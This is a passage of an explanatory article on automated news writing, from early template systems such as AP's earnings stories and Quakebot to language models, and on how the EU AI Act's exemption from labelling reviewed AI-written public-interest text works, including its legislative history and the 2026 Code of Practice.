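# Editorial responsibility as an exemption from disclosing AI-written public-interest text

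## How software came to write news, and the rule on saying so

Automated journalism is the writing of news by software, with human editing that ranges from extensive to none. News organisations have practised it on a large scale since about 2014, at first for company earnings, earthquakes and sports results, and in the past few years for almost any kind of article. Editors and lawmakers still disagree about whether a newspaper should have to tell readers that AI wrote an article if an editor has checked it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required a visible label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Whether that exemption is wise depends a good deal on what editors do with machine-written copy, which newsrooms had handled for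 years before the rule existed.

### Templates and language models

Software writes news in two different ways. In the older one, the template system, people write sentences with gaps in them, and a program fills the gaps from a table of data, choosing among the sentences by rules that people also wrote. In the book chapter *Automated Content Production*, Diakopoulos (2019) compares the simplest kind to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. In more elaborate systems, the program first selects and orders the facts worth reporting, then chooses the wording (a footballer's full name at first, the surname after that), and finally corrects the grammar so that subjects and verbs agree.

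An example with numbers makes this plainer. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency whose copy runs in newspapers across the country, publishes automated stories on company earnings. For its story on Netflix's fourth quarter of 2023, the row of data contained at least this:

| Company | Profit | Profit per share | Average forecast per share | Analysts | Revenue | Revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
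| Netflix Inc. | $937.8 million | $2.11 | $2.20 | 13 | $8.83 billion | $8.72 billion |

The opening sentence needs no judgement, because the program only inserts the company's name, the quarter and the profit into a fixed frame. It chooses the sentence about how the results compare with forecasts by a rule something like this: it subtracts the forecast from the result, then prints the sentence for a miss if the answer is below zero or the sentence for a beat if it is above zero. Here 2.11 − 2.20 = −0.09, so the Associated Press story reads "The results did not meet Wall Street expectations." For revenue, 8.83 − 8.72 = +0.11, so the story includes the phrase "beat Street forecasts".

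Real rules are more detailed than that. AP staff had to set the exact ranges in which a gap between result and forecast counts as large or small, and decide when a miss belongs in the headline, according to *Automation in the Newsroom*, a 2015 Nieman Reports account of how the agency built its system. A result nine cents below a forecast of $2.20 is a shortfall of about 4 percent, and someone has to choose the wording for a shortfall of that size before any company reports one.

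A template system can therefore print a wrong number or pick the wrong sentence, but it cannot print a sentence that nobody wrote. Templates also change the editor's job, because one correction can fix many stories. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used a template system to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the early drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong place. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code, which removed each mistake from every profile that shared it. But as ProPublica's Scott Klein told Diakopoulos, "Editing one narrative does not mean you've edited them all." A change that suits one school can read oddly for another.

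The newer way is the language model, an AI system that composes text word by word from patterns it learned in training. Nobody writes its sentences beforehand, and no fixed table limits what it can assert. It can state false things fluently, though the fluency is recent. As late as 2019, Diakopoulos could quote a research system, trained on newspaper articles, whose summary of a Formula One report included the garbled line "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." He expected news agencies to stay with templates for the time being, since purely statistical systems made unpredictable errors and garbled text would damage an outlet's credibility. Later models no longer garble their text, but they still make errors, which are much harder to spot in smooth prose.

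A template system only turns data into finished stories, but a language model can be used at almost any stage of an article. It can draft the piece from a press release or a reporter's notes, rewrite a person's draft, or summarise or translate a finished article. People usually have drafting in mind. GBH's *Local Gannett-owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025) reported that Gannett, which publishes USA Today and hundreds of other American papers, uses a tool called Espresso to draft articles from community announcements. But when a model translates an article that a journalist reported and wrote in Spanish, the English version also consists entirely of AI-generated text.

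### Four early systems

**Quakebot.** When an earthquake shook Los Angeles on the morning of 17 March 2014, the early story on the Los Angeles Times's website carried the byline of Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, and a note that "this post was created by an algorithm written by the author". Beaujon (2014) reported for the journalism institute Poynter that Schwencke's program, Quakebot, took alert emails from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, put the figures into a template, placed the draft in the paper's publishing system and notified the copy editors. The paper's stated practice was for a reporter or editor to read each draft before publishing it, and a story could be online in under five minutes. The city editor had set the threshold at magnitude 3.0 for the Los Angeles area, which some readers thought produced too many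 stories about small tremors. By 2017 Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes and, according to LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925*, had its own byline.

In mid-2014 the Associated Press, whose staff had been writing about 300 earnings stories a quarter, announced that software would produce up to 4,400, each of 150 to 300 words. The software was Wordsmith, made by Automated Insights, and the figures came from Zacks Investment Research. Under the plan in Colford's announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, staff would read every story at first and later move to spot checks. In the first quarter editors read every draft and compared it with the data. By 2015 the system was producing about 3,500 stories a quarter, and most were published without an editor's review. AP journalists still added reporting to the stories on 80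 companies and looked over those on another 220, together less than a tenth of the output.

Readers got a clear notice. Poynter (2015) reproduced the line at the foot of these stories. It began "This story was generated automatically by Automated Insights", named Zacks as the source of the data, and linked to an explanation of the process. But AP sells its copy to other publishers and does not control their pages. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, AP's progress report from early 2015, the agency said only that it had encouraged its customers to make the links available to readers.

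AP also maintained that automation had cut its errors. Philana Patterson, the business editor who had taught the system what an earnings story looks like, told Nieman Reports that the error rate had fallen but declined to give exact figures. The claim is plausible, since software does not get tired and transpose digits, but it rests on AP's word.

The Washington Post built its own template system, Heliograf, for election night and first tried it on the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. It produced around 330 articles and 600 alerts on the Games, according to *The Washington Post rolls out automation for the Olympic Games*. That November it produced about 500 articles on the American elections, covering every House, Senate and governor's race. The paper had previously covered about 15 percent of congressional races. Heliograf later covered school football. It published 850 articles in its first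 year, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* (2017).

Nobody read these items one by one before they appeared. Digital Trends' *Bye humans!* described the posts as going directly to the Post's live blog and its Twitter account. Columbia Journalism Review (2016) explained that if a score fell outside the bounds the developers had defined as possible, even for a world record, the program sent a message to an internal channel and a reporter looked into it. On election night, staff also checked a sample of the stories, loading them as if from different parts of the country to see whether the text adapted properly. Twitter followers could infer from the account's handle, @wpolympicsbot, that a program was writing the posts, but this was much less explicit than AP's footer.

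**RADAR.** The Press Association, Britain's national news agency, worked with a start-up called Urbs Media to create Reporters and Data and Robots (RADAR), a service they opened to all the country's local newsrooms in June 2018. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019), five data reporters and two editors produced about 8,000 stories a month. Each reporter wrote about two templates a week from government statistics on subjects such as road deaths or hospital waiting times, and the software made about 200 local versions of each, for a total of about 2,000 stories a week.

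RADAR's staff checked about one story in ten by hand before the copy went to local papers, where an editor could also read it. *Press Association is using artificial intelligence to help local news organisations* reported that one of the people behind the service, speaking before its launch, did not expect anyone to publish the stories unchanged. But many did, according to an audit of RADAR's stories from October 2018, which found that print titles reworked about half of them and websites about one in five. The publishing chain JPI Media ran 95 percent as provided, apart from small changes and a local headline.

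Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023), in *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, interviewed eleven people in 2021 and 2022, nine at local news companies and two at RADAR. Most of the local journalists described improving the automated stories with quotes and context, but one editor said that many newsrooms in the group used the copy unchanged. Most interviewees trusted the data because they had no time to check it, and few knew how the system worked.

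RADAR's owners were open with the newsrooms, and the Press Association's *More than 1,000 UK regional news titles now have access to stories* (2018) described the copy as "jointly produced by journalists and artificial intelligence". It is much less clear that readers were told. Several of the interviewees expected readers to be suspicious of AI, and Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling suspect that this fear affected how openly the papers told the public who had written an article. They offer this only as a possibility, based on eleven interviews.

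RADAR has since made bolder claims about its checks. Its editor, Lesley-Anne Kelly, told News Machines, a newsletter on AI in journalism, that "every word we publish was written and edited by human journalists" and that people check everything. RADAR produces over 38 million words a year from 630 projects, according to the same article. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take one person some 2,500 hours, which is more than a full-time working year. Kelly's statement is easy to believe about the story a reporter writes first, but harder to believe about the hundreds of local copies the software makes from it.

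### Netflix's 71 percent and the earthquake of 1925

Two errors from these years show where the checks were missing. On 15 July 2015 Netflix reported a quarterly profit of 6 cents a share. Its stock had begun trading that day after a seven-for-one split, which turned every old share into seven new ones, each worth a seventh as much. The 6 cents equalled 42 cents on an old share, and analysts had predicted 28, so Netflix had done well, as Fortune (2015) reported. The data that reached AP's software did not reflect the split. The automated story therefore set 6 cents per new share against a forecast of 32 cents per old share, and ran under the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". (Divide 32 by seven and the forecast is under 5 cents, so Netflix beat that one too.)

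The story also stated that the shares "have decreased 71%" since January, a line that Business Insider's *Humans* picked out. The new shares were trading at about $98, so a 71 percent fall implies a January price of about $338 for an old share. The equivalent price for a new share is a seventh of that, roughly $48, which means the price had roughly doubled.

Every rule in the template had worked as intended. Nieman Reports found that the system had no automatic warning for wildly unlikely figures, and no editor checked most stories before they went out on the wire. Anyone who followed the company would probably have caught the error at a glance. But people also make mistakes, and a second AP story on Netflix that day, with a technology writer's byline, needed a correction because it placed the split in the previous week (Liedtke's *Correction* carries the amended text). That was a smaller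 error, since the automated story had reported the opposite of what happened. AP corrected the automated story, but uncorrected copies stayed up on some of its customers' sites. By 2019 the agency had an alarm for extreme anomalies, and an editor spent about two hours a month recording stock splits, headquarters moves and similar changes.

The footer did not prevent the mistake, but it helped outsiders explain it. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* used the notice about Automated Insights on CNBC's copy of the story to work out the likely cause the same day, while AP was still saying that it did not know.

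Quakebot's error came two years later. On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of an earthquake that struck near Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925 when they accidentally set off a USGS alert for a new earthquake of magnitude 6.8. The email dated the earthquake 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. According to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), the Los Angeles Times automatically published a story and a tweet at 4:52 p.m., one minute after the alert. By 4:55 the paper had updated the story to say the report was wrong.

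The paper's account of its own procedure does not fit with this. "An editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published," a spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017). If that was the practice, either the story was published without review, or an editor opened and approved it within a minute. In the second case, the editor approved a story about an earthquake that had an impossible date and that nobody in Los Angeles had felt. (The paper later pointed out that a real quake of that size would have shaken the city before the emails arrived.) The USGS emails include a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, as CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* noted. The USGS responded by adding a step in which a person confirms an alert. The Los Angeles Times already had such a step, at least officially, but readers could not tell from the published story whether anyone had carried it out.

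### From unread to unlabelled

Across these four systems, most automated stories were published without anyone reading them one by one, but it is doubtful that most were labelled. AP labelled its stories and did not read each one. Heliograf's stories were not read individually either, and their notice was less detailed. The Los Angeles Times labelled Quakebot's stories but also required someone to read them. Labelling RADAR's stories depended on hundreds of local papers, some of them nervous about it. RADAR was much the largest of the four, producing 8,000 stories a month, or 24,000 a quarter, about seven times AP's output.

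Leaving individual stories unread was more defensible than it may sound, because people had edited the templates beforehand. Sports editors at the Norwegian News Agency went through at least 70 or 80 versions of a football template before it went live, and the agency decided not to automate stories about exceptional matches. After that much testing, reading each story adds little unless the data are wrong, and an alarm can catch some of those cases. AP's and Quakebot's failures both came from bad data passing through sound rules.

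Language models take that defence away, because each article consists of new sentences and carefully editing one doesn't make the next any safer. Someone has to check every article against other sources. Newsrooms that use these models generally say they do this, but disclosure to readers has slipped. MassLive, a news site in Massachusetts, publishes some articles written entirely by AI. Its editor in chief, Ronnie Ramos, told The Shoestring (2025) that staff edit and fact-check them, and that they run under the byline "MassLive Staff" because he would not put a reporter's name on a story the reporter did not write. He presented this as transparency, but a reader who sees the word "staff" is unlikely to think of software. Gannett's papers near Boston published the Espresso drafts under a reporter's byline.

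Beyond these single cases, the blog Mr Branding (2025) summarised a study that ran 186,000 articles from American newspapers through automated detection software. The software classed about 9 percent of newly published articles as partly or wholly AI-generated, with a higher share in small local papers than in large ones. The papers rarely disclosed the use of AI. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the 9 percent is an estimate. The finding on disclosure is more striking, because in 2014 AP put a notice on every automated story even though no model had written any of the text.

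The EU's rule arrived in the middle of this change. The AI Act divides disclosure between two parties. The provider, the company that builds an AI system and puts it on the market, must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark, a hidden signal that lets software detect AI text. The deployer, whoever uses the system under their own authority in professional work, must put a visible label on public-interest text. At a newspaper, the deployer is the paper itself, not each journalist. The exemption covers only the deployer's label. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it applies when someone holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text and either people with relevant knowledge have examined its substance or a responsible editor has exercised real control over it. A spelling check does not count.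 A European newspaper that worked the way Ramos describes, with AI writing the whole article and staff then editing and fact-checking it, could take legal responsibility for the result and print it without a label.

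## How the EU exemption works

Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person (an individual or an organisation) holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also does not apply where the law authorises the use of AI against crime, for example in an automated police warning about a terrorist threat.

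Most of those words are open to interpretation. The fullest reading so far is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover text in paragraphs 130 to 140. They date from 20 July, thirteen days before the rule took effect. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the rule, so a newspaper that ignores them takes a risk.

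### Which texts the rule covers

The disclosure rule applies only to text produced by an AI system, and the template systems of the 2010s probably would not count as one. Recital 12 of the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and a program that subtracts a forecast from a reported figure and prints a fixed sentence when the result falls short does little more than that. If that reading holds, a European news agency could publish thousands of template stories without labelling them, even if nobody had read them.

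The text also has to be published, which the Commission takes to mean that an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can access it, at once or one after another, whether or not they pay. An article behind a paywall therefore counts, but a memo on a company's internal network, a letter to a client or a message in a small closed chat group does not.

Next, the text must aim to inform the public, which the Commission interprets as seeking to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. This covers AI-written editorials as well as news reports. The Commission widened this part of the Guidelines between its May 2026 consultation draft and the July version. The draft excluded text with an entirely different aim, such as entertainment, and gave novels and poems in any genre as examples. The July version has no exclusion for entertainment. It excludes short texts that do not materially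 communicate anything, and its only literary example is the fantasy novel. There was a decent case under the draft for leaving a humorous column about a minister unlabelled, but the July version weakens it.

The last element is public interest, which the Commission also defined broadly. The subject must be relevant to society at large, whether locally or internationally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The listed subjects include politics, courts, policing, public health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, financial, political, scientific and cultural developments. The draft required such developments to have potentially important public implications, but the final text only requires them to be a possible subject of public debate. Nearly everything in a newspaper would probably meet this test, except perhaps puzzles and some sports coverage.

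Many kinds of text outside newspapers also count as public-interest text. The Commission's examples include a listed company's report to investors, a weather institute's storm warning on social media, and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. Advertisements and product descriptions do not count unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

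The duty to label falls on the deployer, which the Commission identifies by who decided to use the AI system and how. If a European agency sold AI-written local stories to 200 papers, as RADAR does with its template stories in Britain, the agency would be the deployer, and a paper that merely printed the copy would not. The Commission would expect the agency to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms with its customers, so that the label reaches readers. That is more than AP did in 2015, when it encouraged its customers to pass on the links. The papers are only "strongly encouraged" to keep the marking.

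The disclosure rule also applies to publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text. It does not apply if the text reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control.

### Review, control and responsibility

Text within this scope needs a label unless it meets both conditions of the exemption. Somebody must have examined or controlled its substance, and somebody must hold editorial responsibility.

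A publisher can meet the condition on substance through either human review or editorial control. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement on the subject deliberately examine the content. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example and requires at least a check of the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor, such as an editor-in-chief, controls the text in practice and has the authority to approve, alter or reject it on grounds of substance.

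The definition of human review requires at least fact-checking. The definition of editorial control mentions fact-checking only in brackets, as an example of the grounds on which an editor might act. A newspaper could therefore argue that its editor controlled an article even though nobody checked its facts. That argument would probably fail, because the Commission rules out "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" for both human review and editorial control. It also rules out checking only spelling or grammar, review by other software, and simply having an editorial policy.

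The exemption also requires that each text itself has undergone human review or editorial control, so checking a sample would presumably not be enough. If a news service wrote stories with a language model and its staff read one in ten, as RADAR's staff did with their template copy, the other nine would need labels unless somebody else examined them before publication.

If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates an article after an editor has approved it, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated text. Any substantive change by AI at that stage voids the exemption. This applies even if the article was originally written without AI, so a newspaper may have to label a reporter's story if AI rewrites it for another format after approval.

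Much of this strictness is new since the May draft, which had no fact-checking minimum, no rule on changes after sign-off, and no mention of automated review in its list of inadequate checks. But the Commission also added that media service providers, the European Media Freedom Act's term for professional news and broadcasting organisations with editorial responsibility, may rely on their existing editorial processes and standards to benefit from the exemption. This gives newspapers more room to decide that their usual procedures count as a review.

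The Guidelines define editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including the prior review or control. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation on media independence, defines it in Article 2(8) as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The Commission accepts that the two concepts are distinct but wants the AI Act's version read in line with media law. For an ordinary newspaper, the publishing company holds editorial responsibility under both definitions.

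The difference matters more outside the press, because others can use the exemption too. The Commission's examples of exempt text include safety warnings that a public official has approved and a listed company's sustainability report that its compliance staff have reviewed. A research centre can use the exemption for its blog. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines require the reviewer and the responsible person to be different people, so the sole owner of a professional newsletter could apparently be both.

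The Commission wants the public to be able to find the identity and contact details of the person, company or function that holds editorial responsibility. In print, these can go in the colophon (the box that lists a publication's staff and address), and online they can go in something like the terms and conditions. The terms and conditions are an odd place for them, because in the part of the Guidelines on labels the Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms of use, on the ground that people often do not read them.

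The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations another reason to review AI text. Under Article 18, a media service provider can get extra protection when a very large online platform wants to suspend or restrict its content. To qualify, it must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* explains. A newspaper that published clearly labelled AI articles without reviewing them would comply with the AI Act but could not honestly make this declaration.

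### One council vote, six versions

Suppose a town council votes nine to six to close the public swimming pool, and the local newspaper covers the decision. In the first three versions below, a language model drafts the article from the minutes. In the others, AI has a different role.

| What happens to the text | Label under Article 50(4)? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks the vote, the costs and the quotations against the minutes and approves the article | No | Someone examined the substance, and the publisher is responsible |
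| An editor corrects the grammar and nothing else | Yes | The check did not touch the substance |
| An editor checks and approves the article, then AI rewrites it for the paper's app | Yes | The rewriting came after sign-off |
| A reporter writes the article, and AI adds a summary that nobody checks | Yes, for the summary | The summary is a published AI text of its own |
| A reporter writes the article, AI translates it, and a person reviews the translation | No | Someone reviewed the AI's version |
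| A reader asks a chatbot about the vote and gets an answer nobody else sees | No | The text is not published |

To publish the text without a label, the editor has to check it against the source as well as read it. If the model reversed a nine-to-six vote, the sentence would still read well, and the editor could catch the mistake only by opening the minutes. The Guidelines set no number of sources and no minimum time, so the paper decides how much further to check.

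The grammar-check version is close to one of the Commission's examples of text that does not qualify for the exemption. In that example, one AI system writes the articles, another reviews and edits them, and a person gives them a superficial grammar check. Using a second AI system does not help because a human has to do the review.

Newsrooms seem most likely to lose the exemption when they use AI to rewrite an approved article for their app. Cutting 400 words to 80 can easily drop the fact that a vote was provisional, so it is sensible to treat the shortened version as a new text. It is less clear how small a change must be not to matter. The Commission first refers to any use of AI to modify, supplement or reformulate an approved text, and only afterwards to "substantive" intervention. Fixing a typo presumably doesn't count. A newspaper in doubt can have its editor review the final version,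 which ought to restore the exemption.

The Commission's Guidelines list an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council decision among the texts that need a label unless someone reviews them. A labelled summary above an unlabelled article looks a bit strange, but it tells readers accurately which part came from a machine. After the May draft, the Commission added the example of a summary that needs no label because an editor has reviewed it.

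The Commission added the translation example at the same time. Under it, a newspaper can publish an AI translation of a journalist's Spanish article into English without a label, provided that a person reviews the English. The Commission doesn't say that the reviewer must read both languages, although it is hard to see how anyone could check the translation's accuracy otherwise. If nobody reviews the translation, it should need a label like any other unreviewed AI text.

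The chatbot's answer may contain, word for word, text that the newspaper would have to label on its website. Article 50(4) doesn't apply to the answer because only one person sees it. Other parts of Article 50 still require the provider to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to put a machine-readable mark on its output. If the newspaper saved the answer and showed it to every visitor, it would presumably have published the answer and would have to label it.

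### Where the clause came from

The Commission's original bill of 21 April 2021 had no rule on AI-written news. Its disclosure duty covered deep fakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people or things and falsely appear authentic. The European Parliament pushed to regulate written text, and at first it wanted something much stricter than a label.

On 20 April 2022, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the bill, its co-rapporteurs, presented their draft report. Amendment 297 would have classified as high-risk any AI system that writes complex text from limited human input, if a person would mistake the text for authentic human writing. Its examples began with news articles, followed by opinion pieces, novels, scripts and scientific articles. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements and undergo a conformity assessment, so the burden would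 have fallen mainly on the companies selling the software. The amendment had no exception for text that an editor had checked. The report's explanatory statement gave "AI authors" of editorial content the same treatment as deep fakes of real people, because of their potential for deception (European Parliament, 2022). In an opinion, the rapporteur of the Parliament's Culture Committee also wanted machine-generated news on the high-risk list (European Parliament, 2022).

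The exemption began as a way out of the high-risk list. Amendment 3237, one of the thousands that followed, kept the high-risk category but excepted systems used exclusively for content that undergoes human review, if a person established in the EU "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for publication. Aleksandr Tiulkanov quotes it in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. The compromise wording of early 2023, a couple of months after the release of ChatGPT, had nearly the same exception for reviewed content. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, described the high-risk listing of human-seeming AI text as a last-minute addition.

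The high-risk listing did not make it into the final law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note the Council's presidency prepared for the negotiations that followed, sets the two versions of the disclosure article side by side. The Council's version covers only image, audio and video. The Parliament's also covers text, but only within its definition of a deep fake, which requires the content to depict people saying or doing things they never said or did. Neither version has a duty to label text on matters of public interest or an exemption for human review.

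Both appear in the column headed "Draft Agreement". The note is dated 1 December 2023, so negotiators must have written the clause in the second half of that year. They reached a political deal on the whole Act on 9 December, and it became law on 13 June 2024.

It is harder to establish who asked for the exemption, because the Council's note doesn't attribute it to anyone. But the note corrects an earlier document and reproduces the wording it replaces, which applied the exemption where a natural or legal person "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for publication. Amendment 3237 had used the same words a year and a half earlier. The most likely explanation is that the negotiators took the Parliament's old exception to the high-risk list and attached it to a new and much lighter duty. That would make the Parliament the source of both halves of the clause, but it wouldn't show which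 member or interest group first wanted the exception.

Amendment 3237 accepted only human review, but by December 2023 the wording also accepted editorial control as an alternative, which suits newspapers. The correction tightened the wording by deleting "is liable or". Somebody is liable for almost anything a company publishes, so keeping those words would have made the condition almost automatic to meet. Deleting them should have made editorial responsibility a stricter requirement than liability, but the Commission's 2026 definition, which refers to ultimate legal responsibility, brought the two close together again.

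### The Code's written policies and labels

The Guidelines explain what the law means, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts drew up the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers of AI systems, and Section 2 is for deployers.

Commitment 4 of Section 2 covers the exemption and divides signatories into two groups. The first is media service providers already subject to editorial standards and to press regulation or self-regulation, which may rely on the exemption by applying their existing review procedures. A newspaper with a working corrections desk and a press council overseeing it, for example, can sign without changing how it edits. The second draft of the Code, from March 2026, had moved in this direction, as the European Commission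 noted at the time.

Every other signatory must have a policy on human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff assigned to review. A bank that publishes AI-drafted commentary on interest rates, for example, might name its head of research as the responsible person and describe which economists read the drafts and what they check. The policy can build on the bank's existing practices and should be in proportion to its size. The Code expressly doesn't require a record of each review, so the policy would give an outsider little help in checking whether anyone had reviewed a particular commentary.

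Where text does need a label, the Code requires the label's main element to be the capital letters "AI", both the same height, unless a national language law requires another acronym. The Commission supplies a free EU icon in three variants: one with the word "generated" for text written wholly by AI, one with "modified" for text partly changed by AI, and a plain one for publishers that want to attach their own explanation. In the Commission's tests with users in several member states, all the designs were easy to notice, but an explicit word made the label clearer. Signatories may use their own label if it follows the same specifications. The Code encourages but does not require them to add a second layer that explains what the AI did.

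The label belongs above or at the top of the text, near the headline, or in a colophon at the start. Other positions are possible if they are clear and consistent, but readers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything, at the latest when they first encounter the text. Signatories may label only the part that AI wrote. AP's old notice was frank and informative, but it would probably not meet these rules because it came at the foot of the story.

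### "And" where the law has "or"

The Code also defines the text it covers too narrowly. Section 2 applies to "published text", which it defines as AI text on public-interest subjects that nobody has reviewed or controlled *and* for which nobody is editorially responsible. Under the Act, a text is exempt from labelling only if it has been reviewed or controlled and someone is editorially responsible for it, so it needs a label if either condition is unmet. The Code's definition leaves out text that meets only one condition.

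| Someone reviewed or controlled the text | Someone holds editorial responsibility | Article 50(4) requires a label | The Code's definition covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the main concern. A newspaper always has a publisher who is responsible for what it prints, so any AI article it publishes unread belongs there. The unchecked summary of the council's vote is in that row, even though the Commission uses it as an example of text that needs a label. The fourth row covers anonymous websites, which are unlikely to sign a code of practice.

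The Code's definition of "published text" is almost certainly a drafting slip. The Code reprints Article 50(4) in full and correctly a page later. The definition also makes no sense if applied literally to Commitment 4, which calls for human review before the publication of "published text", because such text has by definition had no human review. The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code does not replace the Act, so a court would apply the Act if the two conflicted.

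Because of this slip, a company that signs the Code, follows the definition exactly and leaves AI articles that nobody has read unlabelled would break the law without realising it. The error is less likely to be noticed because the Commission has told supervisors to concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Commission's AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the error could be corrected fairly soon.

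### Dates, fines and the value of a signature

Deployers can leave texts unchanged if they published them before the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but texts published from that date are subject to the rule even if AI wrote them earlier. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, gave providers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but it gave deployers no extra time to add visible labels.

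The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a local publisher with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. When setting a fine, authorities must weigh matters such as the gravity of the breach and whether it was intentional. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

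Companies that sign the Code are still subject to all of this, but they have an easier time with supervisors. The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, did so the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Since then signatories have been able to use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and authorities may treat their adherence as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and may get more requests for information. A company that signs must accept all the commitments in a section, though it can withdraw later.

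As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code, 219 of them for the deployers' section. They include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and many small consultancies and advertising agencies. The recognisable news outlets are mostly Lithuanian, such as Delfi and 15min, or Greek, such as Dimokratia and Estia's website. Most of Europe's well-known newspapers have not signed. One reason may be that signing gives them little, since paragraph 140 of the Guidelines already lets any media service provider, signatory or not, rely on its existing editorial processes for the exemption.

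## The case for exempting edited text

European news organisations had asked for something like paragraph 140 well before the Commission wrote it. In a joint statement on press freedom and AI in May 2025, the European Magazine Media Association and the European Newspaper Publishers' Association wanted a label on "purely AI-generated material" (EMMA and ENPA, 2025). They added that this should not prevent editorial teams from using AI if a human reviews the final product and it falls under "legal or editorial responsibility". VAUNET, the association of Germany's private broadcasters, went further that October. Its *Transparency of media content generated by AI* (2025) rejected any labelling duty for content under review or editorial control. VAUNET also wanted the exemption, which covers only text, to apply to broadcasters' work.

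In June 2026, the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, and seven other bodies wrote to the Commission about its draft guidelines. Their letter was about deep fakes, so it applies to text only by analogy. The Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions addressed the text exemption in their comments on the first draft of the Code.

### A responsible publisher or an actual review

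These organisations defend different positions. Some of their arguments imply that a responsible publisher is enough, so that if a newspaper answers for its articles, readers need no notice about the software used to produce them. Elsewhere they claim that checking the text is enough, whoever does it. Under VAUNET's summary, either human review alone or editorial control combined with responsibility would be enough. The unions come close to treating legal responsibility as sufficient. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists propose that certain media outlets with legal responsibility "should be presumed to meet the requirement of editorial control".

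The Act requires both human review and editorial responsibility, for good reason. If the owner of an anonymous website carefully checks every AI-written article against the documents, the articles may be excellent, but a person they wrong has nobody to complain to. When a national daily publishes AI summaries nobody has read, everyone knows whom to sue, but the summaries are no more reliable than a chatbot's answers. An argument that supports only one of the two conditions therefore does not justify the exemption as it stands.

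### The publisher answers for the text

EMMA and ENPA made the accountability argument in a different consultation, on Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which protects media from online platforms. They wrote that professional press content already undergoes "internal fact-checking" and appears under editorial responsibility and liability. The unions add that press ethics apply "regardless of which technological tools are used", and that the risk of harm is therefore much lower than with other users of AI.

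If an AI-drafted article names the wrong local builder as the man convicted of fraud, that builder can demand a correction, sue for defamation and, in many countries, complain to a press council. He doesn't need to know whether a reporter or a language model made the mistake, and blaming the software would not excuse the publisher. Newspapers also publish a good deal of text under their own name without explaining how it was written. A sub-editor may rewrite half of a reporter's story, and a speechwriter may have drafted a minister's opinion piece.

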